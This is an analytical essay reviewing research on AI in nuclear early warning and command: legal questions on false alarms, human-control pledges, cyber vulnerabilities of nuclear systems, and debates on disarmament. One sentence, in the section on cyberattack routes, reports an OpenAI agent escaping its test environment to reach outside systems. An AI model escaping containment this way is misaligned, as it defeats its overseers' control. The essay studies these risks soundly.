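Amoroso and colleagues connect verification to the law on self-defence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict. It did not decide whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival is at stake. The judges were evenly divided, so the president cast the deciding vote. A state that claims self-defence also has to show that its response was necessary and proportionate.

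If an AI system falsely reports an attack and a leader retaliates, believing in good faith that the attack is real, lawyers call the retaliation putative self-defence. They disagree about whether an honest mistake of fact can justify the use of force, and according to Amoroso and colleagues they have discussed the question mainly in relation to cyberattacks. The 2026 chapter raises the question for nuclear warning but does not answer it.

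If the law excused some mistakes, it would presumably matter whether the mistake was reasonable, which would depend on what the state had done to check the alarm. A government might struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable if it had relied on a system whose answers nobody could verify in time. It could reply that the system had an excellent record and that, if it had waited, it might have lost its means of retaliation. The legal question would help little after a nuclear strike, but it could influence how a government designs and tests a warning system beforehand.

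### What the nuclear powers have promised

Because AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations, Tamburrini supports pledges that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But he and his later co-authors think such pledges are not enough, because a leader could keep sole authority to launch and still make a disastrous decision in response to a false warning. They cite the British group Article 36, which argued in the debate on autonomous weapons that human control can be merely formal.

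In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The word "informing" could extend the promise to early warning, but the three countries did not specify what the human has to be able to do. An officer who approved every AI alert within seconds might satisfy the promise's wording, though not the requirement that Amoroso and colleagues propose.

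China joined the United States in November 2024, when presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini found no similar Russian statement as of early 2025, though she reports a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement will remain central. By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had made an explicit commitment by June 2025. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators dropped draft language on AI in nuclear command that Russia alone had opposed, according to InDepthNews.

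The most recent understanding is broader but vaguer. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen 2026).

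Some arms control analysts now make much the same demand as Amoroso and colleagues. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control. Lederer reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

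## How could AI and cyberattacks weaken deterrence even if humans control the launch?

Deterrence depends on what leaders believe about their own and their rivals' ability to retaliate. Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini each describe ways AI and cyberattacks could undermine these beliefs even if people make every launch decision.

### Nuclear forces run on vulnerable computers

Latella is concerned about the security of the computers themselves. In 2021 he wrote about the subject in IRIAD Review and, in May, opened *Cyber-security, Nuclear Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, a webinar run by GI-STS, a science-and-society group in Pisa. His chapter for Battistelli and colleagues gives a much fuller account. Complex digital systems contain flaws that let attackers steal data, alter it or block access to it. Manufacturers mostly fix flaws only after someone reports them. Formal methods, Latella's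 own field, can remove many flaws during design, but companies often consider them too expensive. He worries that the makers of new AI software and devices do not seem to be designing for security either.

His evidence is American because the United States publishes a lot about its own failures. He sees no reason to think other countries do better. In 2013 a Pentagon advisory board reported that the department's own hackers could make military exercises fail with unsophisticated tools. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems then under development.

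A 2022 GAO audit assessed the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, against six basic practices for managing cyber risk. For computing inside the weapons or in contact with them, the agency had fully adopted only one practice, assigning roles and responsibilities. In 2023 it was still compiling an inventory of its systems, and thought its sites might contain hundreds of thousands of industrial control systems. Some older warheads contain very little digital technology, but those due to enter the stockpile from 2030 may contain more.

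Latella also reports more than 12,000 cyber incidents at the Defense Department between 2015 and 2021, though his percentages work out to about 11,900. Attackers installed malicious software in about 98% of the incidents and gained system administrator privileges in 100 cases. The yearly count fell from 3,880 in 2015 to 948 in 2021, but this may partly reflect poor records, since 91% of the incident reports did not give the date of discovery. For 29 of 30 incidents considered critical, nobody produced the report that should have gone to commanders.

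These figures cover the whole department, so they do not show whether anyone reached a nuclear system. The 2022 audit found poor risk management rather than a successful attack, and it concerned warheads and the factories that make them, not the networks that carry launch orders. Latella's evidence makes it hard to assume that nuclear computing is secure, but it does not show how easily an attacker could break in.

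Modernisation may increase the risk. Tamburrini cites Herbert Lin, an American cyber policy specialist, who advised governments to limit the new computing functions they seek for nuclear systems because of the security risks. AI in early warning would be one such function.

### How a suspected intrusion could make a crisis worse

Latella argues that a cyberattack could raise the risk of nuclear war without damaging anything. An attacker can plant a program that stays inactive until a chosen moment. The victim does not know it is there and, even after finding it, probably could not tell who planted it. In a crisis, suspicion of such a program could be enough to make leaders doubt their warning data and wonder whether their orders would reach their forces. A leader who doubts that the country could retaliate after an attack has a reason to strike first, or at least to refuse cuts to the arsenal.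 *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, from the nuclear policy network of the Washington think tank CSIS, also links hard-to-detect attacks to uncertainty about a second strike.

The same doubts could also make leaders more cautious. An officer who suspects that someone has tampered with the warning system has reason to doubt an alarm, and an attacker who has planted a program cannot be sure that it will work. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Cimbala writes in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* that the full implications of combining nuclear and cyber weapons are "still obscure".

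In their joint chapter, Latella and colleagues mention apparent American plans to merge conventional and nuclear command systems, which would add to the uncertainty. If one network served both, an attack meant to disrupt conventional forces would also threaten nuclear ones, and the victim might not be able to tell which the attacker was targeting. Officers would also have to consider whether any strange reading came from an attack designed for AI, such as poisoned training data.

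Siroli is more concerned with speed. In his chapter for Battistelli and colleagues, he writes that an AI system might misread an ambiguous event and respond disproportionately, or that automated systems on two sides might react to each other faster than people could intervene. He also thinks better warning and decision tools could encourage pre-emptive attacks. Rivals would also find it hard to judge each other's AI, because a state that demonstrates what its system can do may reveal how to defeat it.

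Siroli writes that AI shortens decisions from minutes to milliseconds. That may be true of automated cyber defence or of drones fighting other drones, but AI doesn't change how long a missile takes to arrive. He also notes that no nuclear power has announced full integration of AI into nuclear command. If humans keep control of the launch, the fast escalation he describes would have to happen in conventional or cyber fighting. A president might then face a serious war a few minutes after the first incident, with little idea of how it began. Siroli gives no example of this happening, and in his chapter he mostly lists possible dangers without saying how likely they are.

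### Two routes from a cyberattack to a nuclear response

A leader might also use nuclear weapons deliberately in response to a cyberattack. Tamburrini starts from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, under which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", including "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The review gives two kinds of example:

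- attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners;
- attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems.

Both descriptions specify the target but not the weapon, so a cyberattack could qualify. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said in 2020 that it "most certainly could" if its physical effects were comparable to those of a significant conventional attack. Latella writes that the 2022 review leaves the same possibility open.

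Tamburrini examines two attacks on civilian infrastructure and judges that neither came close to the first kind. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplied almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut the pipeline down for a few days. A 2015 attack on a Ukrainian power company cut electricity to more than 200,000 customers for up to six hours. He thinks attacks had not been worse partly because they required so much skilled labour. People had to find the flaws, build the tools, explore the target's network and take control of it. If AI did this work, attackers could do more damage, and do it faster.

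In 2023 Tamburrini quoted a statement from a 2021 book that there was no known public case of machine learning being used to attack a system directly. AI developers have since publicly reported that attackers misused their models, so the statement is no longer true.

Such misuse fits Tamburrini's prediction that AI would take over some of the labour, but it does not show that attackers could do damage comparable to a military attack or break into nuclear command. Nikita Gryazin makes a similar point in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) about an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. He thinks the incident shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, but not that a language model could penetrate nuclear command.

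The second route worries Tamburrini more, because modernisation gives attackers more nuclear computer systems to target. It is also easier to imagine, since an attack on a warning system could matter a great deal without killing anyone. A spy who enters a nuclear network to copy data may look exactly like a saboteur preparing to disable it, so a government might respond to an attack nobody intended.

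On both routes, however, the victim has to decide whom to retaliate against. Latella thinks the victim probably could not identify the attacker. That uncertainty makes deliberate nuclear retaliation harder to justify, even if it adds to the confusion. The American policy of threatening a nuclear response may also discourage other states from attacking nuclear command systems. Tamburrini does not weigh this benefit against the danger.

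### Drones that follow submarines

Missile submarines can deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them. Tamburrini worries that AI-powered vessels could detect submarines as they leave port or pass through narrow straits, and then follow them for long periods. His examples include Sea Hunter, an unmanned American surface ship designed for missions of up to three months, and Orca, a large underwater drone built by Boeing. He also cites a 2020 Australian National University report that considered it at least likely that the oceans would become "transparent" by the 2050s. A country that expected to lose its submarines would depend more on missiles it must launch before enemy warheads land.

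The weakest step in the argument is from tracking a submarine to removing a country's ability to retaliate. An attacker would have to locate every submarine at sea and destroy them all at nearly the same time, because even one survivor could do terrible damage. Suppose a drone has a 90% chance of keeping track of any one submarine, independently of the others. The attacker would then know where a country's whole force at sea is 90% of the time if it has one submarine on patrol, but only about 43% of the time (0.9^8) if it has eight. The danger is therefore greater for a country such as Britain, which may have only one missile submarine on patrol, than for the United States. A breakthrough in sensors that exposed all submarines at once would change this calculation, but Tamburrini's evidence for one is a forecast for several decades from now.

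### Deepfakes and leaders' credibility

A threat to retaliate works only if the other side believes it. Tamburrini argues that deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI, could weaken this belief by making a leader seem inconsistent or irrational. He notes that fake videos of Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin have circulated widely.

This is probably the weakest of his three wider mechanisms. Governments have diplomats and intelligence services, so they do not have to judge a rival leader from online videos. Tamburrini gives no case in which a deepfake changed a government's view of another country's nuclear threats. It is also unclear whether a leader who seems irrational deters less. Richard Nixon hoped that North Vietnam would make concessions if it thought he might do anything.

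Siroli's version of the danger is more plausible. He thinks deepfakes could disrupt communication during a crisis, help one party disguise an attack as someone else's, and make people distrust authentic information. A government might then dismiss a real message of reassurance as fake. A secure hotline between leaders would remove much of this danger, but it would not stop a fake video from frightening the public and pressuring the leaders.

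### Autonomous weapons and a losing nuclear power

In Tamburrini's third mechanism, autonomous weapons give one side a large advantage in a conventional war, and a nuclear-armed opponent that is losing might threaten to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. He takes this argument from *A Stable Nuclear Future?* by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019). A pledge of human control would not help, because the losing leader would make the threat knowingly.

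History supports the last step. During the Cold War, NATO relied on nuclear weapons partly because it expected the Soviet Union to have the stronger conventional army. It is less certain that autonomous weapons would give one side a large and lasting advantage. Siroli points out that much of the technology is cheap and commercially available, and that weaker forces can use it against stronger ones. If both sides had similar drones, the balance might hardly change. The mechanism also applies to any other source of conventional military superiority, so the argument is more about superiority in general than about AI.

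### The case that AI could make deterrence safer

AI might also reduce some of these dangers. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), AI improves strategic warning, though it also brings new vulnerabilities that could lead to accidental escalation. A government has less reason to panic if it can see that its rival is not preparing an attack. Hays argues that modernising American nuclear command can strengthen deterrence if officials urgently address governance and resilience as well as technical upgrades. AI could also help cyber defenders find flaws before attackers do, and it might lower the cost of the formal methods that Latella recommends.

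AI could also help countries check that others are keeping arms control agreements. Participants in Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, held in July 2026, suggested using it to analyse satellite images, identify possible nuclear tests and supplement inspections where a country restricts access. But they warned that the same surveillance could reveal where a country keeps its forces and make those forces easier to destroy.

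Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini describe risks and do not claim that AI can only do harm, so none of this refutes them. But a list of dangers cannot show whether AI makes nuclear war more likely overall. That would require comparing the dangers with the benefits for a particular system and country, which none of the three attempts.

### Does disarmament follow?

All three authors want more discussion between experts and governments. Tamburrini proposes permanent forums on AI and nuclear stability, where AI researchers would exchange scientific information and develop measures to build trust between countries. The joint chapter calls for a thorough debate on military AI, focused mainly on its risks and how to govern them. Siroli goes further and proposes legally binding restrictions, combined with technical standards, transparency and confidence-building measures. He would still allow what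 he considers legitimate security uses. Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty on human control, which would also bind governments.

In 2023 Tamburrini also concluded that the risks from AI provide "new significant motives" for non-proliferation and disarmament. This claim, as worded, is modest and reasonable, because anything that makes nuclear weapons more dangerous is a reason to want fewer of them. But that does not make disarmament the only adequate response. The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank in Moscow, has endorsed a set of expert principles that accept Tamburrini's premise but reject that conclusion. They state that technical measures alone cannot eliminate the cyber threat to nuclear weapons, yet the United States will need a nuclear deterrent as long as such weapons remain central to its security strategy.

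Several narrower limits would address much of the danger. Governments could keep neural networks out of early warning, separate nuclear from conventional command, and agree not to attack each other's nuclear networks. They could also give up plans to launch on warning, so a false alarm would no longer force a decision within minutes. A ban on cyberattacks would be hard to verify, but each government could take the other measures on its own.

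Combining two of Tamburrini's points gives the best argument that these limits are not enough. A country can safely wait out an alarm only if some of its forces would survive a real attack, and for several countries those forces are mainly submarines. If drones could reliably find submarines, giving up launch on warning would become more dangerous, and the case for eliminating nuclear weapons would be stronger. But partial disarmament might make things worse for a time, because a smaller fleet is easier to track. Governments that doubt their forces would survive are also reluctant to reduce them, as Latella points out. To show that disarmament is necessary, Tamburrini would also have to consider whether nuclear deterrence prevents wars, which his chapter does not do.

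### The Rome meetings of July 2026

Two meetings near the Vatican and in Rome took up many of the same proposals. Pugwash held its workshop for 20 specialists on 13 July. More than 200 people, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attended the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War from 14 to 16 July (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

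There is no public evidence that Latella, Siroli or Tamburrini took part in either event. Pugwash does not name the workshop's participants. A photo caption in its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* names eight people from the organisation but none of the three, though many others attended. Tamburrini is connected with Pugwash through his 2026 chapter in *Nuclear Weapon Risks in a Problematic Time*, which collects talks from a conference Pugwash helped organise in Rome in October 2024.

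The workshop's report repeats Tamburrini's argument that the need to check an AI system's output could cancel out the time it saves. Its views on regulation are closest to Siroli's. Participants thought a single treaty would probably not be enough, because AI has many uses and private companies develop much of it. They suggested several layers of rules, from binding prohibitions to industry codes, and some specific safeguards, such as stronger authentication of orders and restrictions on silent software updates. The report does not represent a consensus.

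The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration, is closer to Tamburrini's view. It calls for the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time, along with narrower steps that governments could take sooner, such as reviewing whether anyone could use AI to manipulate their nuclear forces, lowering alert levels and moving away from launch on warning. Gryazin argues that such steps can reduce danger immediately while disarmament talks remain blocked, and that governments can begin with existing tools such as hotlines and advance notice of military exercises.

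The declaration also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, but does not define "reckless". A government could sign such a treaty and still put a neural network in its early warning system if it considered the integration careful.
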